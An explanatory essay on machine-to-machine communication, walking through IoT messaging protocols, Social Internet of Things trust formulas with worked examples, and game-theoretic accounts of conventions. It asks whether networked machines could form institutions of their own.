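# Machine-to-machine communication and the emergence of social institutions among machines

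## What the claim is and the terms it needs

Machine-to-machine communication (M2M) is the exchange of data or commands between devices or programs without a person taking part. For example, an electricity meter may send its reading to the utility's computer every half hour. Some engineers and social scientists think that, with enough of this communication, machines that adjust to one another could develop their own conventions, culture and even institutions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each of those words means.

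For example, a house has a charger for an electric car, a storage battery and a heat pump, which is an electric heating unit. The charger draws 7 kilowatts, the battery and the heat pump draw 3 each, and the cable from the street carries at most 9. If the total goes higher, a safety switch turns off the smaller devices. The charger therefore cannot run at the same time as either of the other two, though those two can run together. One night, while the owner is asleep, the heat pump's controller sends a message over the home network that the pump will run for the next forty minutes, and the charger's controller delays its start.

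These devices belong to the Internet of Things, the physical objects with sensors, processors or motors that report and take commands over a network. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, divides it into sensors that collect data, actuators that act on the surroundings (such as the switch that turns the heating on), and the processing in between. For most of these devices' history, that processing was done by a fixed program. It can now be done by an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing its own actions. Most AI agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text, which can also direct other software or devices. A fixed controller can send only the messages its makers foresaw, but an AI agent told to have the car ready by seven and keep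 the bill low could send the battery's agent an offer in ordinary English.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim, which is easy to accept, is that machines in contact with one another produce collective patterns that nobody designed. Suppose the charger and the battery each start when the solar panels produce a surplus, and each stop when the house begins to draw from the grid. If the surplus is 8 kilowatts and the two devices together need 10, both start, the house draws from the grid, and both stop. The surplus then returns and both start again. This cycle can repeat all afternoon, though no engineer programmed it into either device and neither would do it alone.

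Schneier expects the same sort of thing on a far larger scale, from "millions of tiny goals and billions of interactions". In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024) count a machine's behaviour as social if it influences, and is influenced by, the behaviour of other actors in the system, human or machine. They add that one cannot necessarily deduce the collective outcome from individual preferences and behaviour alone. The flickering charger and battery already behave socially by that standard, so the weak claim requires little.

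The strong form of the claim is that machines have institutions of their own. *Beyond the Internet of Things* (Pticek, Podobnik and Jezic, 2016) comes close to saying this. It compares M2M with related ideas such as wireless sensor networks, and projects from the trends that smart machines will form mostly or completely autonomous communities, bonded by social connections that arise from the machines' needs and circumstances. This is a forecast, and even if it is right, it doesn't describe institutions, because a link that a device forms when it needs one and drops afterwards puts no other device under any obligation.

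Evidence for the weak claim does nothing by itself for the strong one. Between them lie several things that ordinary speech runs together.

### Conventions, norms, institutions and culture

A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. The charger waiting for the heat pump could be a convention. The opposite order would also keep the load under 9 kilowatts, as long as both devices followed it. The charger "expects" something of the heat pump if its program chooses its action by predicting what the heat pump will do, which doesn't require an inner life. If one manufacturer wrote the order into both devices, the owner would see the same behaviour every night, but it would be a factory setting, not a convention.

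A norm is a shared statement of what a party must, may or must not do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005), who studied how communities manage shared resources, shows how to put a norm into a formal model. In her Snatch Game one household can put goods out for exchange, and a second household can either trade or simply grab them. Without norms the first household foresees the grab and offers nothing, so both lose the gains from trade. Ostrom then writes the second household's valuation of a grab as

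u₂ = π₂ − δ

where π₂ is the material payoff and δ is what breaking the norm costs the household that breaks it. In her example snatching is worth five units more than trading, so the norm protects the goods only if δ is above five. A weaker norm is still a norm, and it changes nothing.

For people, δ comes from guilt or pride, or from the shame and esteem that follow when others are watching. It is less obvious what δ would be in a charger. Suppose the charger would save 40 cents by starting at once, which would knock the heat pump off the supply. An engineer could add a penalty for doing this to the quantity that the charger's program minimises, and the charger would wait if the penalty were more than 40 cents. Ostrom's formula does not distinguish that penalty from a norm. But it is hard to call the penalty *shared*, because the charger did not get it from any other machine and the other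 machines may have no record of it. With language models, a norm can at least be located somewhere else, since the messages that all the agents read can include the sentence "the charger must wait".

Ostrom doubts that norms are enough. She argues that the norm against snatching can hold without enforcement only if the community is fairly stable, every household teaches the norm to its children, and every household knows that the others do too. Even then, a small clique that enjoys the thrill of snatching could undo years of peaceful exchange. Communities therefore need rules to back up the norms, and they need institutions in the strict sense: lasting systems of rules and roles, with consequences for breaking the rules, that survive the replacement of their members.

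Teaching children involves culture, the practices and information that a population produces, passes on and selects. Ostrom, following the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, describes human language as "a second system of 'heredity'" that links generations and lets behaviour change much faster than genes do. In a machine culture, machines would have to produce, pass on and select the practices and information. Culture can exist without institutions. For example, a population of chargers might pass on a trick for reading the tariff, with no consequences for a charger that ignored it.

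### A grammar of institutions

A decade earlier Ostrom had worked out with Sue Crawford how a shared habit differs from a norm, and a norm from a rule. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), take apart the statements that make up an institution, much as a grammarian parses a sentence. A full statement has five parts: who it applies to; whether they must, must not or may; the action; the conditions under which it holds; and an "or else", the penalty for a breach. A statement with all five is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the "must" as well it is only a shared strategy. The charger's habit looks like this at each stage:

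| Statement | Who | Must or may | Does what | When | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | The charger | | waits | while the heat pump is running | |
| Norm | The charger | must | wait | while the heat pump is running | |
| Rule | The charger | must | wait | while the heat pump is running | or else the battery gives it no stored power until morning |

An observer could not tell these three cases apart while the charger waits. They differ when it starts early. Under a shared strategy, the other controllers' prediction was wrong, and they revise it. Under a norm, the early start is also a breach, and an observer would look for evidence that it was treated as one, such as a violation recorded in a log or a message of complaint. Under a rule, the battery withholds its power and the car charges at the expensive morning rate.

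The line between norm and rule is less clear than the table suggests. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique that shares most of its title with the original, argues that outside routine behaviour one can always assume some "or else" behind an institutional statement. If somebody always minds a breach a little, then every norm is a rule with a vague penalty. The argument has some merit, and machines add a version of the problem. Without the safety switch, a charger that starts early might blow the main fuse and lose its power. That consequence is unwelcome, but no party imposed it. Crawford and Ostrom list the physical world separately from rules, norms and strategies among the things that structure a situation. It seems best to keep the word sanction for a penalty that some party imposes on another for breaking a rule, which means a blown fuse is not a sanction.

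An institution can have all five parts without being the machines' own. In Kenya, the company M-Kopa sells solar equipment on a payment plan and switches it off remotely when a customer stops paying. This rule has all five parts, including the "or else", and a device carries out the penalty, but people wrote the rule and people bear the penalty.

Crawford and Ostrom define institutions as "enduring regularities of human action" in situations structured by rules, norms and shared strategies. This definition is too wide for the present question because it includes regularities that rest only on a shared strategy, so a charger and a heat pump with a settled habit would nearly qualify. It is also too narrow, because the word "human" excludes machines from the start. A fair test of the strong claim has to drop "human" and require what Crawford and Ostrom call the "or else", a sanction for breaking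 a rule.

### From telemetry to the study of machine behaviour

Engineers worked on machine-to-machine communication before sociologists studied it. Machines were already exchanging signals by wire early in the twentieth century. In 1968 the inventor Theodore Paraskevakos, while working on a way to show a caller's number on the receiving telephone, conceived devices that combined telephony with computing, and in 1977 he founded a company for the automatic reading of electricity meters. Siemens set up a department in 1995 to build a module that let machines use the mobile telephone network, and early versions were used in payment terminals and vehicle trackers. Much of this was telemetry, in which a device reports measurements remotely and a central computer or a person makes the decisions. Sociologists have little to study in such systems until devices answer one another directly and have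 to judge which of the others to rely on.

In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, the sociologist Steve Woolgar (1985) surveyed what people were then saying about artificial intelligence and expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules of human specialists. He suggested treating AI as an occasion to re-examine sociology's central axiom, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, place the paper in a mid-1980s literature on automated judgement and on how people and machines share responsibility.

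No solid tradition of research followed. Rezaev (2025), in *How to Ask the 'Right' Questions about Artificial Intelligence in Social Sciences?*, partly blames Woolgar's question, which he thinks misdirected scholars. He wants them to start from human-centred AI. Gane and Burrows argue that AI matters more because of who owns it and the institutional arrangements around it than because of any intelligence in it. Neither argument shows that machines cannot form institutions. But ownership matters to the phrase "of their own", because a company or household owns nearly every machine in question.

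The empirical programme came from *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed studying intelligent machines as "a new class of actors", through observation and experiment, as ethologists study animals. The paper has 23 authors, from fields as far apart as robotics, economics and anthropology. One practical reason for the proposal was that companies keep much of the important code secret, and even open code may not let anyone predict what a system will do among other systems.

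They adopted the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour. For the waiting charger, the questions are roughly these. What in its program and surroundings triggers the wait? Did the behaviour come from a programmer, from training data, or from the charger's own experience? How does waiting benefit the people who buy chargers, so that chargers of this kind spread? Which earlier designs passed the behaviour down to this one? All four questions apply to a single machine, a collection of machines, or machines and people together.

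Rahwan and colleagues' examples of collections of machines include swarms of tiny robots, the programs that edit Wikipedia, and the trading algorithms behind sudden market crashes. Most of these are simple systems, and the researchers use "AI agent" for both simple and complex algorithms, a much looser sense than today's. They note that research on collective behaviour has mostly dealt with simple agents, and that what more might emerge among sophisticated ones is an open problem. They also raise the possibility that machines will learn from one another across generations, though they put the word "culture" in quotation marks.

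Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, takes up that problem now that hundreds of language-model agents can be brought together. The essay draws on the idea of a social fact from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. A social fact is a collective regularity, such as a language or a currency, that exists outside any individual and constrains what individuals do. An "artificial social fact" would be a pattern that emerges from repeated interaction among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any one of them, and can then shape the behaviour of others. Bülbül also asks what it would mean if new members adopted the pattern and it persisted regardless of any single agent's preferences. An agent can write "I trust you" without meaning what a person means by it, and Bülbül thinks it unsound, at this stage, to conclude that AI systems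 have a society.

### Four tests

Bülbül's essay supplies three tests for telling an institution from a mere pattern, and Crawford and Ostrom's "or else" supplies another.

1. The pattern is not reducible to one machine.
2. It shapes newcomers.
3. Breaches have consequences.
4. It outlasts its members.

One can check whether the waiting depends on more than one machine by running the charger alone and reading its settings. If the charger still pauses from two to three every night with the heat pump unplugged, the pause does not depend on the heat pump. The waiting also fails this test if all the devices have identical settings, because the manufacturer's choice then explains each device separately. The afternoon flicker of the charger and the battery passes this test, but it probably passes no other.

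To test whether the pattern shapes newcomers, the owner can install a charger of another make with no order of precedence in its program. If after some nights it also waits, the pattern has shaped it, provided that it waits because of how the battery and the heat pump behave towards it and not because the installer programmed the order in. Consequences have to come from another party in response to the breach, so the battery's refusal counts but the blown fuse does not. In a real house, the slowest thing to check is whether the pattern outlasts its members, because all three devices have to be replaced one after another, over perhaps fifteen years, to see whether the charger still waits. The same check takes an afternoon in a simulation, which is one reason to be careful about interpreting persistence there.

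None of the four tests establishes who made the rule. A utility could penalize every early start and let the chargers, including newcomers, learn from the penalties until no charger from the first year was left. That arrangement might well pass all four tests, but it would still be the utility's institution. The strong claim therefore requires evidence of where the rule came from and who can change it, in addition to the test results.

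## How connected machines exchange messages and come to trust one another

Before a charger can routinely wait for a heat pump, the two devices have to exchange messages. A message has to reach the receiver, which must be able to interpret it and have some reason to rely on it. Engineers solved delivery long ago, and they have solved interpretation for narrow subjects. Most of what they know about trust comes from simulations.

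### One reading, from thermometer to heat pump

Suppose an outdoor thermometer measures −2 °C, and a heat pump's controller needs that reading to decide how long to run the pump tonight. Each device needs an address, which tells the network where to deliver data. A very simple object, such as a tag that only responds to a radio signal, has no internet address, so a more capable device called a gateway connects on its behalf.

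With the protocol MQTT, the thermometer doesn't need the heat pump's address. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019) specifies that the thermometer publishes its reading to a server under a topic, such as "house/outside/temperature". The server then forwards the reading to every device subscribed to that topic, including the heat pump's controller. The standard offers three levels of delivery. "At most once" suits a thermometer, because another reading will soon follow a lost one. "At least once" guarantees arrival but allows duplicates, and "exactly once" is for cases such as billing, where a duplicate would charge somebody twice. The protocol can also notify other devices when one drops off the network unexpectedly.

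The controller could instead ask for the reading when it needs it. Shelby, Hartke and Bormann (2014), in *The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)*, specified a web-style protocol for devices with little computing power. The controller sends the thermometer a GET request, much as a browser asks for a page, and the thermometer returns the value. A PUT request would change a setting. According to applied-ee's technical guide *CoAP*, the fixed header takes 4 bytes, while the headers of an ordinary web request commonly exceed 200, and a typical request fits into a single frame of a low-power radio network. CoAP was built for UDP, a basic transport method that doesn't guarantee delivery, so its message layer has its own support for reliable delivery, as Bormann, Lemay and colleagues (2018) explain in *CoAP (Constrained Application Protocol) over TCP, TLS, and WebSockets*.

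For years, many manufacturers built a separate system on top of these protocols for every product. oneM2M, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies, specifies a common service layer, software that sits between the applications and the network. This layer registers devices, stores their readings, controls who can see them and notifies subscribers. The makers of the thermometer and the heat pump can write for the same interface, whether the messages travel by MQTT or CoAP.

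None of this determines what "−2" means. OASIS describes MQTT as "agnostic to the content of the payload", so the server would forward the same two characters if they stood for degrees Fahrenheit or a change in voltage. The devices need a shared vocabulary, which engineers call an ontology when it formally defines kinds of things and their properties. *Managing the Internet of Things based on its Social Structure* (Nitti, 2013), a doctoral thesis from the University of Cagliari, describes a platform with a very small shared vocabulary. Each object can store up to 16 kinds of data. Twelve of the fields have fixed types, such as temperature in field 1 and voltage in field 3, and application developers decide what goes into the other four.

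In this arrangement, people fix the meaning of messages before the machines exchange any. The thermometer and the heat pump interpret field 1 the same way because a programmer wrote the same list into both. By the definitions used here, their agreement is therefore a factory setting, not a convention.

### Requests, offers and promises

A reading gives the charger information, but the heat pump may also need to ask the charger to wait, and the charger may need to commit to waiting. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, created a language for such exchanges between programs. Every FIPA message is labelled with the act the sender performs by sending it. The standard has 22 acts, including informing, requesting, proposing, agreeing and refusing. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a person who says "I promise"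 is making a promise, not just describing one.

In a FIPA exchange, the heat pump's controller sends a *request* that the charger stay off until 2:40. The charger replies with *agree* or *refuse*. If it agrees, it later reports that it has done as asked, or it sends *failure*. The messages carry a conversation identifier, so the charger can conduct several exchanges at once. They can also name the vocabulary that defines their terms. A machine can auction a task by sending a call for proposals, to which other machines reply with offers.

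FIPA defined its acts by the sender's beliefs and intentions. A program that informs another of something is supposed to believe it and to intend the other to believe it too. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside a program can inspect its beliefs, so nobody can check whether it complies with the standard. He wanted to define the acts by the commitments they create between the parties, which a third party can observe. Under his definition, the charger's *agree* is a promise to start at the agreed time. If the charger then starts at 2:10, the battery's controller can compare that with the agreed time and establish that the charger broke its commitment.

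Singh's version is more useful for understanding institutions, because a norm must be shared by several parties, and a publicly recorded commitment can be. But it still lacks a penalty for breaking the commitment. Under FIPA's rules, a charger that breaks an *agree* faces no penalty unless a programmer or another machine adds one.

### What the newer agent protocols add

FIPA's language had few users outside research. Language models have since made part of it less necessary, because a program built on one can interpret an offer in ordinary English.

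Two newer protocols connect such programs. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect a model to tools and data. The heat pump's control software can run an MCP server, which lists the actions the software can perform, such as "set the target temperature", and gives a plain-language description and the required input format for each. The model picks an action and supplies the input, and the server carries out the action and returns the result.

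In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for connecting one agent to another. Each agent publishes a card with its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a message that opens a task, which passes through states such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions, memory or tools. In June 2025 Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic handed MCP to a fund under the same foundation that December.

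Unlike FIPA, which labelled the kind of act, A2A labels the progress of the work. If the charger's agent writes "fine, I'll hold off until 2:40", no field in the A2A message marks this as a promise, and the heat pump's agent has to infer that from the wording. The agents can therefore make arrangements that no standards committee foresaw, but an auditor has to interpret the text to find out who promised what.

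Language models already control household devices through MCP. Home Assistant, an open-source program for running devices from many manufacturers, added an MCP server in early 2025, which lets a model read the thermometer and switch on the heat pump. One model then controls many devices for one household. Bargaining between separate agents, such as the charger's and the battery's, would be a further step.

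Both protocols let a machine require the other side to log in, but neither provides a way to decide whether to believe the other side's answers after that. For example, a thermometer fixed above a warm air vent can log in correctly and still report 9 °C on a freezing night.

### Friendships between objects

Atzori, Iera and Morabito (2011), in *SIoT*, proposed a Social Internet of Things, in which objects would find and judge one another partly through their relationships, as people do. These relationships are between the objects, not their owners. A device that needs something searches among its "friends", and then among their friends. The three engineers expected this to cope better with billions of devices than existing search methods. For example, a computer that can't connect to a printer could look for another computer on the same network that had already solved the problem. A car with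 a recurring fault could look for cars of the same brand, model and year.

They defined five kinds of relationship. Nitti later built a prototype with a test for each, and gave each a weight between 0 and 1 for calculating trust.

| Relationship | Which objects it connects | How the prototype sets it up | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Objects of the same user | The same user has registered both | 1 |
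| Co-location | Objects that stay in the same place | Both have a fixed location, and it is the same one | 0.8 |
| Co-work | Objects that cooperate on one application | They meet repeatedly at a workplace | 0.8 |
| Social | Objects whose owners meet | They meet repeatedly | 0.6 |
| Parental | Objects that one manufacturer made in the same period | Both are the same model | 0.5 |

Here, two devices "meet" if they are within range of each other in two separate half-hour periods at least eight hours apart. When two neighbours' phones meet, the first detects the second's hardware address by short-range radio and sends it to a central server. The server checks that the address belongs to a registered object and that the timing conditions hold, then stores a friendship request. Once the second phone has sent matching data about the first, the server creates the relationship. Each phone then receives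 a key that lets it read the other's data.

A friendship in the prototype is a permission to read, which a server grants when certain conditions are met. Objects lack the intelligence people use to choose friends, so software in Nitti's system manages their relationships. Nitti put this software only on the server so that devices and gateways not built for the scheme could take part without an update. When registering an object, the owner chooses which of the five relationships it may form. The server also needs constant updates on where owners go to tell which objects have met, and Nitti counts this constant communication as a weakness of the design.

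### "Machine socialization" as a standard

In November 2015, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved a standard called Recommendation Y.4001, *Machine socialization*, which describes how machines can cooperate through their relations with one another. In the introduction, ITU expects networked machines to "evolve intellectually and then converse with one another", and wants their socialization to reach a level corresponding to human social relations.

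The procedure ITU then describes is much more modest. A user, who may be a person or another machine, gives a machine a task. The machine works out which capabilities the task needs. If it lacks one, it searches for a machine that has it, forms a relation with that machine and completes the task. It then releases the relation, and the socialization ends. In this standard, a "relation" is an association that lets machines share or provide a capability, including the schedule of who does what. ITU gives the example of a portable machine that can do one set of jobs at home and another at the office because it has different neighbours in each place. A companion recommendation in ITU's *2015 Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2016) lists working together among the most important features of socialization.

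A relation that ends with the task is too short-lived to be an institution. But ITU recommends that a device in a home or an office, where the neighbouring devices seldom change, keep a record of its past relations so that it can restore them quickly. The same standard requires machines to isolate a faulty device from a relation, and another machine may take over its task. Isolation somewhat resembles a sanction, since other machines exclude a member because of what it did, but they are responding to a malfunction rather than a broken rule.

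Y.4001 also requires machines to verify who owns another machine, because relations can form between devices with different owners. If the heat pump gets data from someone else's devices, those devices may not serve the interests of the heat pump's owner.

### A formula for trust

Nitti, Girau and Atzori (2014), in *Trustworthiness Management in the Social Internet of Things*, offered two ways for an object to decide whom to rely on. In the "subjective" model each object works out its own score for every friend. In the "objective" model, all objects consult one shared set of scores. Nitti's thesis sets out the mathematics of both. The subjective score, with simpler letters than the original, is

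T = (1 − α − β)R + αD + βF

R is the other object's position in the network, D is direct experience of it, and F is the opinion of the friends the two objects share. All three lie between 0 and 1. Nitti's preferred weights are α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, which leaves 0.3 for R.

Position is the number of friends the two objects have in common, divided by one less than the asking object's total number of friends. Only shared friends count, so an object can't raise its score by befriending objects that aren't friends of the asker.

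Direct experience is more complicated, because the formula has to work before there is any. After n dealings,

D = [ln(n + 1) / (1 + ln(n + 1))] × E + [1 / (1 + ln(n + 1))] × S

E is the record of past dealings, with equal weight given to the average rating over the last 50 and the average over the last 5. S is a starting value. The formula uses only S when n is zero, and S matters less as n grows. S is the average of the relationship's weight from the table above and one minus the object's computing power. Nitti sets computing power at 0.8 for devices such as phones and 0.2 for simple sensors, reasoning that a smart object is more able to cheat. *A Subjective Model for Trustworthiness Evaluation in the Social Internet of Things*, by Nitti, Girau and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the formula in which the object's intelligence is a separate fourth term.

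Suppose the thermometer on the wall has failed. The heat pump's controller can get the outdoor temperature from a sensor in the garden next door or from one on a garage across the street. The controller has 11 friends. Three of them, the heat pumps of other houses, are also friends of both sensors, so R is 3/10 = 0.3 for each sensor. Both sensors have a "social" relationship with the controller, which gives a starting value of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

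The controller has taken 20 readings from each sensor. The garden sensor gave 18 good readings, including 4 of the last 5, so its record is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The garage sensor gave 12 good readings, including 2 of the last 5, so its record is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. After 20 readings, the record makes up about 75 per cent of direct experience (D), and the starting value makes up the other 25 per cent. D is therefore about 0.81 for the garden sensor and 0.55 for the garage sensor.

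The other three heat pumps have had similar experiences. Each rates the garden sensor at 0.8 and the garage sensor at 0.4. The scores are therefore

garden: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

garage: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.43

and the controller uses the garden sensor.

### When the friends lie

Suppose an intruder takes over two of the three neighbouring heat pumps and makes them rate the garden sensor at 0 and the garage sensor at 1. If the controller gives all three friends equal weight, their average opinion of the garden sensor falls to 0.27 and that of the garage sensor rises to 0.80. The scores become 0.50 for the garden sensor and 0.55 for the garage sensor, so the controller switches to the worse sensor, although the garden sensor still scores higher in the controller's own records.

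The controller can defend itself by weighting each friend's opinion by that friend's credibility. In Nitti's model, credibility is 0.7 times the controller's direct experience of the friend plus 0.3 times the friend's position. At first this doesn't help, because the two compromised heat pumps have a good history. If direct experience is 0.9 and position is 0.4 for each friend, all three have a credibility of 0.75, and the controller still believes the lie.

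But the controller then receives a bad reading from the garage sensor, and it rates both the sensor and the friends who gave advice. A friend who recommended the sensor (an opinion of 0.5 or more) gets the same rating as the sensor, here a bad one, and a friend who advised against it gets a good rating. If repeated bad ratings lower the controller's direct experience of the two liars to 0.3, their credibility drops to 0.33, while the honest heat pump keeps at least its 0.75.

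| Situation | Friends' opinion of garden sensor | Friends' opinion of garage sensor | Garden score | Garage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three friends honest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Two lie, equal credibility | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Two lie, after losing credibility | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The garden sensor is narrowly ahead again. In practice it would regain the lead sooner, because each bad reading also lowers the controller's own rating of the garage sensor, an effect not included in the last row.

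The damage from lies is also limited, because friends' opinions have a weight of 0.3 and can't reverse a lead of more than 0.3 on the other two terms. But with 20 readings from each sensor, the lead is only just over 0.3 even if one has a flawless record and the other a hopeless one. With fewer readings, three lying friends could always reverse the lead.

Nitti's model includes defences against other tricks. Each dealing can be weighted by importance, so that an object can't earn trust with a hundred trivial temperature readings and then use it to make one fraudulent payment. The average over the last five dealings shows when an object that behaved well for months has just started to behave badly. If the source isn't a direct friend, the formula multiplies the scores along the chain that leads to it, so trust falls quickly with distance. For example, three links of 0.8 give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8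 ≈ 0.51.

Ratings can travel back along the same chain. Nitti acknowledges that an object that has done nothing wrong can receive a bad rating because it connects to an unreliable part of the network. Human communities also sometimes punish people for their associations, but those people can usually appeal.

The formula also assumes that the controller can tell a good reading from a bad one. It might check an outdoor temperature reading against how fast the house cooled overnight, but if it could always check readings this way, it would have little need to request them. Marche (2023), a later Cagliari thesis, focuses on this weakness and proposes measures for evaluating whether the feedback itself contains errors.

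### What ran and what was simulated

The trust calculation is much less proven than MQTT and CoAP, which are working standards. Nitti tested it on about 800 simulated objects, an average of seven per person, with a quarter of them malicious by default. There was no large dataset of how objects move, so the simulation derived their movements from those of people, taken partly from a computer model and partly from users of Brightkite, a location-based social network.

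In the easiest test, the malicious objects cheated everybody. The objective model's shared scores worked best, with 99.9 per cent of dealings succeeding after about 4,000 of them. When the malicious objects treated close contacts well and cheated the rest, the subjective model's private scores took longer to become accurate but overtook the shared ones after about 7,000 dealings. An object that cheats only strangers gets a mixed reputation in a shared record, but its cheating is clear in each victim's private record. The subjective model also worked better when many objects were malicious. When half of them were, the objective model's success rate was about 70 per cent, and it fell steeply as the proportion rose further.

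These results deserve some caution because the simulated cheats' behaviour matched the assumptions behind Nitti's formula. The smart malicious objects always behaved well towards objects with the same owner, home or workplace, and always cheated objects that were merely the same model. The formula gives its highest weights to the first three relationships and its lowest to the last. An intruder who took over every device in one house would not behave this way, and the ownership weight of 1 would help the intruder. Nitti took the weights from research on trust between people, and notes that no practical evidence about objects existed.

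Recommendations may also matter less than the attention they receive suggests. When Nitti and colleagues raised the weight of friends' opinions from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6, the success rate went from 92 to 94 to 93 per cent. Lowering the weight of direct experience from 0.4 to 0.1 had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 93 to 88 per cent. In that population, an object could have relied mostly on its own experience. Nitti and colleagues also report that the models isolate almost all malicious objects, but that exchanging ratings adds network traffic.

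Nitti built the prototype on ThingSpeak, an open-source platform for storing data from devices. This early test version could create relationships and groups among registered objects, but it did not include the trust calculation or the search through friends. The engineering faculty at Cagliari was developing applications for it, such as one that would detect when a professor and at least half of a class were in the same room and then alert the missing students. Ten years after the first prototypes, researchers still had little data from real objects, and Marche had to generate a dataset before testing trust models against the attacks described in the literature.

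### Designed links, undesigned network

A sceptic can object that none of this belongs to the machines, because engineers chose the five relationships, the eight-hour gap between meetings and the weight of 0.6, and owners decide which relationships their devices may form. Nitti writes that the human is responsible only for setting the rules of the objects' social interactions, but such rules are most of what an institution consists of. In *An Internet of Social Things*, Nansen, van Ryn and colleagues make a related point from the study of design. They treat objects as participants in social life, with histories and relations of their own, but place them in networks that include people. Without people in those networks, they add, the objects' impact is inconsequential, at least to humans.

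Engineers wrote the rule for when two phones form a link, but they didn't choose which phones would link or design the network that resulted. Nitti simulated 2,000 people for 11 days, each with about ten objects, and measured the distances between linked objects. The distances followed patterns that no engineer had written into the rules. For objects with the same owner, they followed a power law, which means there were many short links and a few very long ones. Long links were much rarer between objects whose owners had met.

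This reply is correct and supports the weak claim that machines in contact produce patterns nobody designed, but it is less impressive than it first appears. The simulated people chose destinations by distance from home and by popularity, and their objects went with them, so the pattern of links largely reflects human routines. Nobody designed the individual links, but Atzori, Iera and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Internet of Things (SIoT)*, chose their policies for forming relationships so that the resulting network would be easy to search.

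The trust scores support the reply better than the links do. Two identical heat pumps on different streets would end up relying on different sensors, and you could not tell which ones by reading the pumps' settings. The difference depends on their dealings with other machines, as the first of the four tests for an institution requires. Those dealings would also influence a newly installed heat pump that consults its friends. The scores also give bad service a consequence, because other objects stop sending requests to an object that provides it.

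However, this consequence probably does not harm the object, since a thermometer that nobody consults uses less battery power. A programmer could make the loss matter, for instance by letting the thermometer earn credit for each reading and spend that credit on services it needs. The machines in these models cannot make such changes themselves. They can raise or lower one another's scores, but they can't add a sixth relationship, change the weight of 0.6 or make lying about a neighbour's sensor carry a heavier penalty than a wrong reading.

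## How machines settle on shared conventions

In the Cagliari models, engineers fixed every rule before the first message. A convention can arise only where the design leaves open a choice between two or more ways of acting that would work equally well. Both very simple programs and populations of language models can settle such a choice among themselves. How much of the language models' agreement comes from their interactions is less clear.

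### Lewis's coordination problem

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). Suppose a battery and a heat pump can exchange messages on radio channel 1 or 2, and each controller has to pick a channel with no information about the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't.

| | Heat pump picks channel 1 | Heat pump picks channel 2 |
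|---|---|---|
| Battery picks channel 1 | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| Battery picks channel 2 | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

Either match is stable, because a controller that changed channel alone would lose 150 points. But the table gives no reason to prefer one match to the other. If the battery's controller assigns probability q to the heat pump picking channel 1, its expected score is 100q − 50(1 − q) on channel 1 and 100(1 − q) − 50q on channel 2. Channel 1 is better whenever q is above one half. Each controller's choice therefore depends on its prediction of the other's choice.

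Lewis resolves this circularity by appealing to precedent. If the two controllers met on channel 2 yesterday, each has a reason to expect the other there today. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that each party knows of the regularity, knows that the others know of it, and so on. That requirement is demanding for a device like a heat pump, and the definition of a convention used here does not include it.

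The charger that waits for the heat pump is a less pure case because it would save 40 cents by going first. Experimenters prefer the pure case, in which every option has the same payoff, because payoffs alone then can't explain which option a population adopts.

### The naming game

With more than two machines, a precedent between one pair may clash with a precedent between another. The naming game is a model of how a whole population gets past this. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, describe the standard version, in which every agent starts with an empty list of words for some object and the following steps repeat:

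1. Pick a speaker and a hearer at random.
2. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete every other word.
4. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word.

Suppose the controllers of the charger, the battery, the heat pump and the solar panels need a name for the hours after midnight when electricity is cheap. They might settle on one as follows.

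| Meeting | Speaker → hearer | Word | Charger | Battery | Heat pump | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charger → battery | dal (invented) | dal | dal | | |
| 2 | Heat pump → solar panels | kip (invented) | dal | dal | kip | kip |
| 3 | Battery → heat pump | dal | dal | dal | kip, dal | kip |
| 4 | Solar panels → charger | kip | dal, kip | dal | kip, dal | kip |
| 5 | Heat pump → charger | dal (match) | dal | dal | dal | kip |
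| 6 | Charger → solar panels | dal | dal | dal | dal | kip, dal |
| 7 | Solar panels → battery | dal (match) | dal | dal | dal | dal |

After the seventh meeting, every exchange succeeds and no step can introduce another word. The outcome depended on the fifth meeting, when the heat pump had both words and happened to send "dal". If it had sent "kip", three of the four machines would have held only "kip", which would probably have become the shared word.

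The number of meetings a population needs to reach consensus grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). A population a hundred times larger therefore needs a thousand times as many meetings, or ten times as many per agent.

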